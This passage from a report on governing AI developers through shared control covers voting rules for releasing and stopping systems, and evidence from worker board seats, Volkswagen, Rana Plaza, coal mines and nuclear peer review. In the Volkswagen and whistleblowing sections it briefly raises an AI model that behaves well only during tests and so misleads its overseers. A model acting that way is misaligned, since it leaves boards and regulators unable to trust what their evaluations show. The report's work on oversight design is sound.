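| Two of three must agree | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Any one may stop | 99.2% | 48.8% |

Unanimity was the strictest rule for releases, but for shutdowns it leaves almost half of the unsafe systems running. A board that required everyone's consent for all major decisions would be very cautious before release and very permissive afterwards. To be equally cautious throughout, it would have to require everyone's consent to start a system and let any one group stop it.

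Sah and Stiglitz prove that accepting a project only if every evaluator approves it leads to the same decisions as accepting every project unless an evaluator vetoes it. They add that vetoes may need more coordination, because the evaluator who rejects a project has to tell the others. An emergency stop also needs coordination, because the group that orders it must be able to reach whoever runs the computers at any hour.

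Letting any one group stop a system could produce the constant interruptions that Critch and Krueger feared. A safe system would pass all three independent reviews only 13% of the time.

The number of safe systems that stay stopped depends on the rule for restarting them. If all three groups must agree to restart a system, and they make fresh, independent judgements after the stop, 1.6% of unsafe systems and 76.2% of safe ones end up running. If a majority can restart it, the figures are 11.1% and 94.9%. So letting any one group stop a system but requiring all three to restart it would keep most of the protection and recover about half of the safe systems lost in the first vote. In practice, the second judgement would rarely be independent of the first, because a group that has just raised an alarm may be reluctant to admit that it was wrong.

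The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to make an AI system easy to stop, but it has to be weighed against any harm the interruption would cause. Pausing a training run wastes money and time, while switching off a system that helps run a power grid might endanger people. For the power grid system, it might be better to require a majority vote to switch it off, or to let one group briefly restrict its use while the others investigate.

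### Relying on somebody else's veto

In these examples, the groups vote honestly on what they have found, but a voting rule can also change how people vote. Sah and Stiglitz found that evaluators in a hierarchy apply a lower standard than those in a polyarchy because they know somebody else will check the project. If three groups each became lenient enough to approve 58% of unsafe systems, requiring unanimity would be no safer than relying on one careful group that approved 20%.

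When a release requires a unanimous vote, even a conscientious board member may have a reason to ignore signs of danger. Her vote changes the result only if all the others vote yes. If she has found a problem, she might reason that when everyone else approves the system, they probably have good evidence and she has probably made a mistake, so she votes yes too.

The earlier figures show when this reasoning is sound. Suppose that safe and unsafe systems are equally common and that the other two members voted honestly. Their approvals make the system 16 times as likely to be safe as unsafe, and her own alarm lowers that to four times as likely. She should then approve if a disaster would do less than four times as much harm as a safe release would do good. But if the others reasoned the same way, their approvals don't reflect real checks and are only weak evidence that the system is safe.

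*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that when jurors vote strategically, a unanimity requirement may produce a high probability of both convicting innocent defendants and acquitting guilty ones. People usually expect the requirement to acquit more guilty defendants but protect innocent ones.

With three groups, the problem is less worrying for catastrophic risks, because the harm would be far more than four times the gain and an alarmed member should still vote no. But each new member multiplies that threshold by four, so it reaches 64 times the gain with five members and more than a million times with twelve. Members of a large council in which everyone has a veto may therefore have more reason to defer to one another than members of a small one.

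The result depends on jurors being unable to talk to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) separately considers allowing limited communication and allowing a mistrial, in which a divided jury neither convicts nor acquits. With either change, there are general conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly, and unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other rule. An AI board could have both features if its members compared their findings before voting and a split vote led to more tests.

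People vote strategically to some extent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave groups of three or six people a task similar to a jury's. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory of strategic voting predicted individual votes well but group decisions less well. This result is a good reason to make board members publish their findings before they vote, but it doesn't show that unanimity is worse than majority rule.

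### When a majority contradicts itself

Suppose that a board's policy allows a release only if a model's dangerous capabilities are low and its safeguards work. The three members disagree:

| Member | Is capability low? | Do the safeguards work? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User representative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff representative | Yes | No | No |
| Public representative | No | Yes | No |
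| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so a board that votes on the conditions separately will release the model. Only one member believes that both are true, so a board that votes directly on release will refuse. Each member's answers are consistent with the policy, but the majority's three answers contradict it. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) present the same pattern for a court where most judges find that a contract was valid and most find that the defendant broke it, but only one finds him liable.

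A better voting procedure would not entirely remove the problem, because no procedure that meets certain minimal conditions can guarantee consistent group judgements on connected questions. List and Pettit proved this in 2002 and discuss the theorem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004).

A board is also more cautious when it votes once on release than when it votes separately on each condition for release. Suppose that a model should be released only if it lacks dangerous capabilities and has working safeguards. Three members decide by majority, and each independently judges each condition correctly 80% of the time. If the model has dangerous capabilities but working safeguards, the board would release it 6.9% of the time with a single vote and 9.3% of the time with separate votes. If the model meets both conditions, the figures are 70.5% and 80.3%.

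Before it knows the members' views, a board should decide whether to vote on each condition separately or hold a single vote on release. Otherwise a chair who wanted to release the model could ask for separate votes, and one who wanted to stop it could ask for a single vote. Separate votes do have the advantage of showing which safeguard the members doubt, so the developer knows what to repair.

### Many vetoes protect the default

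If the groups can't agree, whatever is already happening continues. The political scientist George Tsebelis, who built a theory of government on this observation, calls anyone whose agreement is needed for a change a "veto player". He argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows or their aims grow further apart, because fewer changes suit all of them.

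Letting each group veto changes makes an unreleased model harder to release and a released model harder to withdraw. Vetoes over changes to a company's safety policy would protect a weak policy as much as a strong one. A founder who wanted to avoid new restrictions might therefore be happy to give every group a veto, as long as the existing rules suited him.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) found that the voting rule had a large effect when language models negotiated with one another. In 24 cases of conflict, majority rule changed the status quo 15 times. Unanimity changed it twice, both times in ways that benefited everyone. Groups that required unanimity also did less harm to members whom a majority might have excluded. People might compromise more readily than these models did, or hold out for longer.

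The designers of a board can choose what happens by default when its groups disagree. If approval for a model expired after six months, a disagreement over renewal would end its use, and anyone who wanted to keep it running would have to persuade the others. Vetoes would then protect the public after release as well as before it. But one group could also force the withdrawal of a useful system by refusing to renew its approval.

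A milder default would restrict the system without switching it off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines AI chips whose rules need approval from a certain number of parties, such as governments. If the rules expire, a chip can fall back on a stricter basic set. Chips that run existing services could continue under rules that prevent their use for research, while every major party kept a veto over the chips used to develop new AI. A disagreement would then halt development, but people could keep using existing systems.

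The fallback might also persuade states to accept a scheme that gave them no veto, because a state that disliked the new rules could return to the basic ones. But major states would probably refuse to be shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely, so they may reject a default strict enough to protect the public.

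## Do companies with several groups on the board take fewer risks?

In 1951 Germany began requiring some companies to give workers seats on the board. Economists have since used changes in the rules to compare companies that had to do this with similar companies that didn't. They have mostly measured pay, debt and profits rather than disasters, but little other evidence comes as close to an experiment in making owners share control of a company with a second group.

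### Workers on German boards

A German stock corporation has two boards. The executive board runs the company day to day. The supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay, can dismiss them, and often has to approve large investments. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees and half of it in larger ones. Outside coal, steel and mining, workers with half the seats still have less power than the owners, because the chair usually comes from the owners' side and can break a tie.

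Owners who vote together can therefore outvote the workers, whether workers hold a third or half of the seats. But Lin, Schmid and Xuan (2016) note in *Employee Representation and Financial Leverage* that workers' representatives tend to vote together while owners often disagree, so workers with half the seats sometimes win. By this report's definition, a third of the seats is not shared control, and half is borderline.

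Until 1994, nearly every stock corporation had to give workers a third of its board seats, however few people it employed. A reform then abolished this rule for companies with up to 500 employees founded on or after 10 August 1994, but older companies had to keep their worker directors. Small companies founded just before and just after that date therefore operated in the same economy under different board rules. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared companies founded in a two-year window around the date.

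The comparison is fair only if founders couldn't choose which side of the date their company fell on, and they had little chance to. The government wanted to abolish the rule for all small stock corporations, while the opposition wanted to keep it for all of them. They agreed on the cut-off only in late May 1994. An older company couldn't escape the rule by registering again as a new stock corporation. Jäger and colleagues found no rush of new companies just after the date. They also looked at limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect, to check whether companies founded later differed for some other reason.

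Wages were between 0.4% and 2.3% higher at companies with worker directors, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. These companies also had more buildings and equipment, which contradicts the old prediction that owners would stop investing if workers could claim part of the returns. An earlier version of *Labor in the Boardroom* covered more financial outcomes and found no clear effect on how much companies borrowed or on their borrowing costs.

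The two groups of companies were also about equally likely to survive. Closure is the closest measure of disaster in the data, so this is some evidence that giving workers a minority of board seats doesn't make a company much riskier or safer. The comparison slightly understates any effect because some of the newer companies grew past 500 employees and had to give workers board seats anyway.

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, reviewed the wider research on worker representation and concluded that its effects on workers and companies are zero or small. They suggest three reasons:

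- The laws give workers little authority, and representatives say they have little influence except over immediate working conditions.
- Companies in these countries often consult their workers informally, even where no law makes them do so.
- Unions and labour laws may already have won most of what worker directors could win.

If the first reason is right, the German results show how little a group gains from seats that others can outvote, but not what would happen if a second group had a veto. The review mentions proposals to make every company decision require approval from two bodies, one elected by shareholders and the other by workers. Nobody has tried this under the existing worker-representation laws, although equal boards in German coal and steel come close.

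### Half the seats, steadier profits and more debt

Lin and colleagues studied the effect of raising workers' share of board seats from a third to half. A company with 1,990 German employees should closely resemble one with 2,010, but only the larger one has to give workers half the seats. They compared 103 companies with 1,500 to 2,500 employees between 2005 and 2013. They also used data on 203 companies from 1972 to 1983 to see what changed when the law introduced the rule.

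In the first comparison, companies where workers had half the board seats got just over 10 percentage points more of their financing from debt. In the second, the difference was about 5 points. More debt usually makes a company more fragile, so this looks like extra risk.

Lin and colleagues argue that the companies could borrow more because they had become safer. Workers receive fixed wages and banks receive fixed interest for as long as a company survives, so neither gains much from a gamble that pays off, and both lose if the company fails. A bank may therefore lend more readily when workers can restrain the owners. Companies where workers held half the seats made fewer takeovers, had steadier profits and cash flows, and paid about 1.5 percentage points less on their loans. The effect on debt appeared only where no bank already owned part of the company.

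A company could avoid the rule by keeping its headcount just below 2,000. Lin and colleagues found no unusual cluster of companies just below that number, but they accept that they can't rule out avoidance. Their main sample is small for this method, but the result held when they looked only at companies within 100 employees of the threshold. The finding about loan costs is weaker, because it is based on 61 companies of all sizes.

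Even if the explanation is right, the chance of bankruptcy may not have changed much, because the owners borrowed more once the workers had made the business steadier. An AI developer could similarly treat a respected safety board's approval as a reason to attempt more dangerous projects.

The effect on debt also varies between countries. *When employees have their say on capital structure* found that worker directors led to less debt in small private companies in Sweden, where workers gain a right to board seats once a company has more than 25 employees. These directors were a minority with limited voting power. The study attributes their influence to the access to company information they gave unions, so such access may sometimes matter more than a few votes.

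### Workers may resist a shutdown

Boards that are cautious about new risks aren't always willing to stop old ones. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Employee Board Representation and Capital Investment*, used the same 2,000-employee threshold to study how companies react when their prospects change. In growing companies, boards with half worker seats responded more strongly to good investment opportunities, though less so if the business was risky. In shrinking companies, these boards cut investment less readily, which Jin and colleagues interpret as workers resisting the closure of failing operations. The reluctance to cut was stronger in high-risk companies.

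Staff may not make an AI company more cautious. Cancelling a project is often the safe choice, but the people working on it can lose their jobs. Engineers at a frontier developer can probably find new jobs more easily than factory workers can, but many of them own shares in the company, which gives them another reason to keep a project going.

Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp (2025) studied the 1976 law that gave workers half the board seats in large companies, and found that wage bills then responded less to changes in revenue. If sales fall and the wage bill doesn't, profits fall further. Some of the apparent safety for workers may therefore come from shifting risk to the owners. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the steadier profits that Lin and colleagues report, unless the companies' sales became steadier too.

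Worker directors can also make deals with management. In 2009 Germany gave the whole supervisory board responsibility for executives' pay, which increased worker directors' say over it. Lin, Schmid and Sun (2026), in *Employee Representation and the Manager-to-Worker Pay Ratio*, found that managers' pay then rose relative to workers' pay at companies where workers held half the seats, with no matching change in performance. Worker directors may have supported higher pay for managers in return for something their own voters wanted. A developer could win support for a risky release in the same way.

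Investors seem to think shareholders lose real power when workers hold half the board seats. Gorton and Schmid (2004) found that German companies with equal numbers of worker and shareholder representatives traded at a 31% discount to those where workers had a third of the seats. The companies also differed in size, so the seats may not explain the whole gap. A lower share price doesn't by itself count against shared control, because the price would fall whether workers protected unneeded jobs or blocked a gamble that would let owners profit at other people's expense.

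### Boards with more varied directors

Research on American companies has looked instead at how much directors differ from one another. Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker (2018), in *Board Diversity, Firm Risk, and Corporate Policies*, scored boards on how much their members varied in sex, age, ethnicity, university, financial expertise and experience on other boards. They compared these scores with how much each company's share price fluctuated. Their data contained 21,572 yearly observations of large and medium-sized companies, excluding banks and utilities, from 1996 to 2014.

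In a simple comparison, companies whose boards were one standard deviation more varied than average had annual volatility 0.8 percentage points lower. But a risky company may choose its directors differently, so this doesn't show that the board caused the lower volatility. Bernile and colleagues therefore looked for differences between boards that didn't come from the companies' own choices. Directors prefer boards they can reach easily, so a company with direct flights to places where varied candidates live tends to have a more varied board. Airlines are unlikely to plan their routes around how much risk one company takes.

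By this method, the same increase in variety reduced volatility by 24 percentage points, thirty times as much as in the plain comparison. Bernile and colleagues suggest that risky companies deliberately choose varied boards, which would hide the benefit in a plain comparison. Alternatively, the flights may predict board variety too weakly to give a reliable answer. By convention, a predictor of this kind should score at least 10 on a standard test of strength. Bernile and colleagues report that theirs does, but their t-statistic of 2.8 for the flights implies a score of only about 7.8. Weak predictors can greatly exaggerate an effect, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

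Companies with varied boards also borrowed less. German companies with workers on the board borrowed more, yet both teams concluded that the boards they studied made companies less risky. A company's debt is evidently a poor guide to how cautious its board is.

Varied boards reduced a company's risk less when markets were turbulent, perhaps because quick decisions are more valuable then. They also had less effect when more of the directors had served for a long time or owed their seats to the chief executive. Companies with varied boards spent more on research and got more patents per dollar. More productive research is normally good, but at an AI company it could create dangerous abilities sooner.

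Bernile and colleagues acknowledge contrary results. One study found that banks with more women on their boards took more risk around the 2008 financial crisis, and another linked ethnic diversity to more volatile performance. Shareholders elect the directors of a typical American company, so the Bernile study mainly tests whether diverse boards make steadier decisions when one group controls the company.

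A steady share price doesn't necessarily mean low risk either, because a company with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year would have an 83% chance of getting through the study's 19 years without one.

### Whose interests, and how much expertise?

Banks are a harsher test, because their failures in 2008 hurt many people who had no say in how they were run. Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz's *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe* (2012) compares the share returns of large banks in many countries between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, by the usual measures of good governance, had lower returns.

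A bank's shareholders can gain from a gamble while lenders, depositors and taxpayers bear much of the loss, like the developer in the invented release example. A board that serves shareholders faithfully may therefore take too much risk. The study's results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because the boards may have made reasonable bets that turned out badly. Share returns also measure the owners' losses rather than the public's.

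Having many politicians on their supervisory boards didn't protect Germany's public banks in the subprime crisis. For *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (2009), Harald Hau and Marcel Thum collected the career histories of almost 600 supervisory board members at 29 large German banks. Members at the public banks had less experience in finance and management than those at the other banks, and banks with less competent boards lost more in the crisis.

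With only 29 banks, it is difficult to separate the effect of the boards from other differences. Many public banks had borrowed heavily before the state stopped guaranteeing their debts in 2005, and then needed somewhere to invest the money. A more expert board might have faced the same temptation. Still, a director who can't understand a complicated security has little chance of seeing the danger in it. A public representative who couldn't follow an AI company's test results would have the same problem, and would need expert staff or independent advisers.

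### When talking makes a group bolder

In *Moderation in Groups* (2010), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira studied an Alaskan lottery in which people bet on exactly when the ice on a river will break up in spring. Groups placed less extreme bets than individuals, which supports the idea that members' errors partly cancel out. But groups don't always settle on a middle view, and these bettors chose their own partners and had no conflicting interests to resolve.

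Discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme. In a 1969 French experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that students who already admired Charles de Gaulle admired him more after discussing him, and that their dislike of Americans also grew. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie later asked small groups, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss political questions such as climate change. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike.

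These results are compatible because the Colorado groups began with a shared leaning that discussion could strengthen, while people guessing when ice will break have none. The experiments measured opinions rather than decisions with serious consequences, so the shift might be smaller on a real board. But a founder, an investor and an engineer who were already optimistic about an AI system could leave a meeting more confident than they entered it, even though they would count as three stakeholder groups.

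### Volkswagen

Few large companies have given more groups a place on the board than Volkswagen. Workers' representatives held half of the 20 seats on its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, which had about a fifth of the shareholder votes, appointed two more members. A special law required a two-thirds majority of the board to approve building or moving a factory, so the workers' representatives could veto either.

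In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had been cheating on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected when a car was being tested and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Guillaume Chossière and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the excess pollution from the cars sold in Germany alone would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe.

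The workers and the state government both had strong reasons to protect jobs, and sales of diesel cars supported those jobs. No board member was specifically responsible for representing the people who would breathe the fumes. The workers' veto didn't help those people either, because it covered factories and not emissions.

Blaming worker directors for the fraud would be unfair, because prosecutors charged engineers and executives, and a board can't veto what managers hide from it. Companies without worker directors have faced similar accusations. Cummins, an American engine maker, later agreed to pay $1.675 billion to settle claims that it fitted engines with devices to cheat emissions tests, though it admitted no wrongdoing. We can't tell from one case whether Volkswagen would have behaved better or worse if shareholders alone had controlled it.

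The Volkswagen case shows that financial risk can be a poor measure of harm to outsiders. While the cars' pollution went unnoticed, it had no visible effect on the company's share price. The shares lost about a third of their value in two days after the pollution was exposed, when the harm could begin to fall. A study that measured risk by share-price volatility would have recorded the danger years late.

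Giving board seats to car dealers or parts suppliers would have added more groups that wanted to sell cars. A representative of the people exposed to the fumes would have had a better reason to ask about them, but would have needed evidence from outside the official tests as well as a vote. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by measuring the cars' exhaust while driving them. A director who saw only the official test results would have had no reason to object. An AI model that behaved well only during tests could mislead a board in the same way.

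## Do accidents fall when the people at risk share control?

Garment workers and coal miners are usually the first to die when their workplaces are unsafe, so they have a personal stake in safety. Nobody on Volkswagen's board had the job of representing people with that kind of stake. In a few industries, workers like these have gained real power over safety, and researchers can count deaths and injuries, which measure harm more directly than a company's debts or share price.

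### Two programmes after Rana Plaza

In April 2013 large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh. The bank and shops on the lower floors closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in because they had no safe way to refuse. The building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 of them. Auditors had checked two of its factories against a voluntary industry standard shortly before the collapse.

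Foreign brands that bought clothes from Bangladesh responded with two five-year safety programmes, the Accord and the Alliance. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) compared them using 69 interviews with people from the programmes, unions, brands and factories, among others. The Accord was a legally binding agreement between brands and unions. Two months later, some American brands that critics had attacked for not signing the Accord launched the Alliance, which Gap and Walmart led.

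| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Three brands and three unions, with a chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency | Four brands, outside experts and an independent chair; unions only advise |
| Member brands | More than 200, from 20 countries | 29, nearly all North American |
| Factories, October 2016 | 1,646 | 770, half of them also in the Accord |
| Brands' legal duties | Pay fees, stay five years, keep up orders for two years, accept binding arbitration | Pay fees, stay at least two years |
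| Inspection reports | Public | Public |
| If a factory punishes a worker for raising a safety concern | No member brand may buy from it | Each brand decides for itself |
| Factories cut off by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |

Under the Accord, a union could take a brand to arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the result. The unions therefore shared control of what the brands did, although the factory owners had no seat. The brands had almost sole control of the Alliance. The president of the factory owners' association sat on its board at first but resigned in 2015.

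The two programmes inspected factories in much the same way. They agreed on common standards based on Bangladesh's building code and accepted each other's inspections at the factories they shared. The Accord also made its reports available in the local language, and its staff stepped in when managers tried to keep union representatives out of an inspection. At the time of the disaster, though, only 65 of about 1,500 Accord factories and 21 of 598 Alliance factories had a union.

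The programmes differed more in how they protected people who complained. The Accord protected workers who believed a building was unsafe. The Alliance had no rule against reprisals for its first nine months. It then adopted one at the request of its labour advisers, but the rule covered only imminent and serious danger to the worker's life.

At one Dhaka factory, union members used an Accord inspection report to complain that the building was carrying too much weight. The managers forced nine workers to resign. After a six-month investigation, the Accord told the factory to reinstate them with back pay or lose its Accord customers, and the factory complied. The same threat failed at another supplier, BEO Apparel, whose managers sacked 48 workers for attending a meeting that the Accord had called. The managers refused to rehire the workers, and the owner eventually closed the factory.

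The Alliance relied on a telephone helpline, which took almost 99,000 calls in a little over two years. About a fifth of the problems that callers reported were about safety, including locked fire exits and cracked walls. The Accord's complaints procedure had received 67 complaints by then. Donaghey and Reinecke think the Accord's method did more to teach workers to defend themselves, but it was slow and hard to use without a union. A frightened worker can ring a helpline from home, so the helpline may well have uncovered more hazards.

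### Did the unions' votes get more repairs done?

The Accord reported that by mid-2018 its factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections. The Alliance reported 93% when it closed at the end of that year. By these self-reported rates, the Alliance, which gave workers no vote, did at least as well as the Accord.

The comparison is poor, though, and the differing dates are only one reason. Half of the Alliance's factories also supplied Accord brands, so they were under pressure from both programmes. The other half may have been larger or richer than the typical Accord factory, since they supplied a small group of big American retailers. The Alliance also cut off more than twice as many factories as the Accord did, even though its list was less than half as long. Dropping a slow factory removes its unfinished repairs from the average without making its workers safer.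 A better study would follow factories that belonged to only one programme, match them by size and type of building, and count the dropped ones as unrepaired.

The two programmes also influenced each other. Donaghey and Reinecke found that the Accord set a high standard for inspections and openness, and that the Alliance had to come close to it to be taken seriously. If they are right, the unions' power in the Accord probably explains some of the Alliance's success, and a brand-run programme with no such rival might have achieved much less.

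Death counts also don't show which programme worked better. Bangladesh's garment factories had no major accident between Rana Plaza and late 2016, although inspectors had found serious hazards in almost all of them. That record is encouraging for both programmes. In July 2017, a boiler exploded at Multifabs, an Accord factory, and killed 13 people. Union representatives had helped govern the Accord for four years by then, but its routine inspections covered only buildings, wiring and fire safety, not boilers.

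### Unions in American coal mines

Coal mining allows a much larger comparison. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, studied 2,645 underground mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010, most of them without a union. Safety committees at union mines could inspect the mines themselves and accompany government inspectors. A contract between the main miners' union and an association of mine operators also let these committees, whose members were themselves at risk, shut down a dangerous section in extreme cases.

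Union mines were on average more than three times as large as non-union mines and ten years older. Morantz adjusted for size, age, productivity, past injuries, past penalties, mining district and the use of longwall machinery, which shears coal from a wide face. In some models, she also included confidential data, such as the thickness of the coal seams. In her main model, union mines had about 24% fewer serious injuries, such as amputations, fractures and burns, and about 65% fewer deaths for the same hours of work. The estimate for deaths is imprecise, with a plausible range of 29% to 83%, because only 353 miners died during the period.

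However, union mines reported 35% more of the less serious injuries than non-union mines did. Morantz thinks the reason is reporting. A miner who fears for his job may keep quiet about a strained back, but a manager can hardly hide a severed finger or a death. Union mines compare better on injuries that are harder to hide, as one would expect if non-union mines underreported minor ones. Some union members may also have exaggerated their minor injuries. Counting every injury equally would have made union mines look 15% more dangerous. Comparing AI developers by the number of incidents they disclose could likewise make the more open ones look less safe.

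It is less certain that the unions caused the difference. Miners at dangerous sites may be more likely to form a union, in which case the study understates the benefit. But owners who neglect safety may also be the best at keeping unions out, which would exaggerate it. Morantz also checked 164 mines that gained or lost a union. Deaths were again about 60% lower with a union, but serious injuries were only 10% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. She puts little weight on this check because more than half of these mines had also gone through a major disruption, such as a new owner or a collapse in output.

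The benefit appeared mainly at larger mines, and for serious injuries it became clear only after the late 1990s. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no benefit, although the union was already campaigning for safety. Morantz favors the explanation that the union needed years to train people to use their powers well. A new AI safety board might have the same difficulty and much less time to learn.

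Even a data set this large contains few disasters. An explosion at the non-union Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010, about a tenth of all deaths at non-union mines over the 18 years. Explosions at a union mine in Alabama killed 13 in 2001, about a sixth of the union total. The study is therefore stronger evidence about roof falls and machinery accidents than about disasters.

### Committees that mostly advise

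Many countries require or encourage joint health and safety committees, in which workers and managers discuss hazards. The eCampusOntario textbook chapter *Joint Health and Safety Committee* explains that these committees advise rather than decide. Most of them therefore don't give workers a share of control.

For years British officials claimed that safety committees with union representatives halved injuries. They relied on a 1995 study by Barry Reilly and colleagues, who estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees at factories where managers handled safety alone and 4.9 where unions chose all the workers on the committee. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to repeat the analysis with the same survey. They estimated 5.1 injuries under managers alone and 4.5 with the union committees, a difference that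 was not statistically significant. The original study used 42 variables to explain injuries at only 432 factories, so small changes in how researchers sorted the factories could produce very different results.

Nichols and colleagues still concluded that safety should not be left to managers. *Facts and figures*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reports that their later work found fewer injuries where unions chose some of a committee's members than where managers and workers did not cooperate on safety at all. But the *worker engagement participation and representation literature review* from WorkSafe New Zealand, the country's safety regulator, found no basis for estimating the effect on injuries and advised the agency not to claim one.

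Reviewers agree more about what makes committees effective. *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives in influencing workplace health* (Walters, Nichols and colleagues, 2005) lists strong laws, effective outside inspectors, committed senior managers, competent assessment of hazards, and representatives who are independent of management and backed by a union. A Canadian review of 31 studies reached similar conclusions and added training, good information and a clear, broad mandate. Without these conditions, a committee can be nearly useless. According to *Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19*, some committees in Ontario exist only on paper, and workers may not know who represents them.

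These conditions make the evidence harder to interpret, because a company that meets them is probably well run in other ways. In five chemical companies that Walters and colleagues visited, those with the best consultation also managed safety most systematically. Consultation may have improved safety, or good managers may have brought about both the consultation and the safety.

Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) reports a randomised trial in 84 Bangladeshi garment factories. The brands in the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety enforced a legal requirement for worker-manager safety committees, starting with a randomly chosen group of the factories. Those factories complied more fully with the law and became somewhat safer by several measures, but the improvement came mainly from factories that already had better management. The trial is the best evidence that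 committees themselves can help. However, the brands forced the factories to listen to workers without giving the workers a share in running the programme.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

American nuclear power is the strongest counterexample to the idea that safety requires shared control. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they fund and govern. Neither the plants' workers nor nearby residents have a vote.

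The institute sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes institute staff and experienced employees of rival plants, who know the shortcuts a tired crew might take. The team watches people work for a couple of weeks and then grades the plant. The grade isn't public, but the chief executives of the other companies see it, and a poor one can raise the plant's insurance costs. Joseph Rees, who wrote *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute, thought embarrassment in front of fellow executives was one of its most effective tools.

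The companies have unusually good reasons to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, they expected that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. Federal law also requires the owners of all other reactors to help pay if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million for each reactor.

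Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by around 2000. The United States has not had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island. But the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same years, operators gained experience, and no group of American reactors remained outside the institute for comparison.

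The institute could also call on the regulator's power. For years, the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives left. Rees concluded that the companies listened to the institute partly because they feared what the regulator might do if they didn't.

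A nuclear plant isn't really under single-group control, because the government can shut it without the owner's consent. This makes the counterexample narrower than it first looks, but it still suggests that an industry can reduce accidents without giving workers or neighbours a vote, provided that somebody else can stop its operations.

The institute and the regulator can both miss the same danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. The corrosion had gone on for years while both were inspecting the plant.

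### Power, information, protection and exposure

In the cases with the best results, somebody outside management could stop the work or cut off the money. The brands could stop buying, the miners' committees could close part of a mine, and the regulator could shut a reactor. The auditors who visited Rana Plaza had no such power, and brands often kept buying from factories that failed audits. Binding power therefore looks close to essential, but the people at risk don't have to hold it themselves. Workers had no vote in the Alliance, but its factories still made most of the repairs.

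Inspectors in these industries also knew what to look for. An engineer can check the load on a column against the building code, and everyone in coal mining knows that gas explodes. Nobody has a comparable code for a frontier AI model. Mine accidents were also common enough to learn from, though even with 78,102 injuries to study, Morantz could estimate the effect on deaths only roughly. We have no such record of catastrophic AI failures, so an AI board couldn't improve by trial and error, as the miners' union may have done.

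Protection from retaliation probably transfers better to AI, because it doesn't depend on understanding the hazard in advance. An engineer who suspects that a model is behaving differently under test needs to be able to say so, just as a garment worker needs to be able to report a crack. The coal figures suggest how much goes unreported when people are afraid. The nuclear institute partly avoids this problem by using inspectors from other companies, whom the plant's manager can't sack.

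Being exposed to a harm is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. The workers who went inside Rana Plaza had the most to lose. People in danger may also need the wages that a shutdown would cost them, and if they expect to wait a year for compensation, they have a good reason not to report a crack. When unsafe Accord factories closed for good, the unions had to negotiate compensation with the owners, and workers at only one of the first eight had received the full amount by late 2016. The Alliance often paid part of what it owed within days.

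Nuclear operators risk mainly their money, and they can reduce that risk by inspecting one another. A law could similarly make every frontier AI developer pay part of the damage that any other developer caused. But most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions when they founded the institute, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, and the worst accidents could cost far more than all the developers together could pay.

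## What happened when AI companies gave outsiders a say before 2025?

Some AI companies have let people outside their management advise on products, approve releases or even dismiss the chief executive. Few of these overseers had a power as dependable as a miners' committee's right to close part of a mine. A law, charter or contract can give a group formal power over a decision, but the practical power to make that decision last often belongs to whoever supplies the staff, money or computers that the company can't do without.

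### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to discuss difficult uses of AI, such as facial recognition. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Kent Walker named eight members, including several academics, a former American diplomat, the head of a technology start-up and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report on its discussions. It had no power over any product. Google picked the members, who spoke for themselves, not for any organisation.

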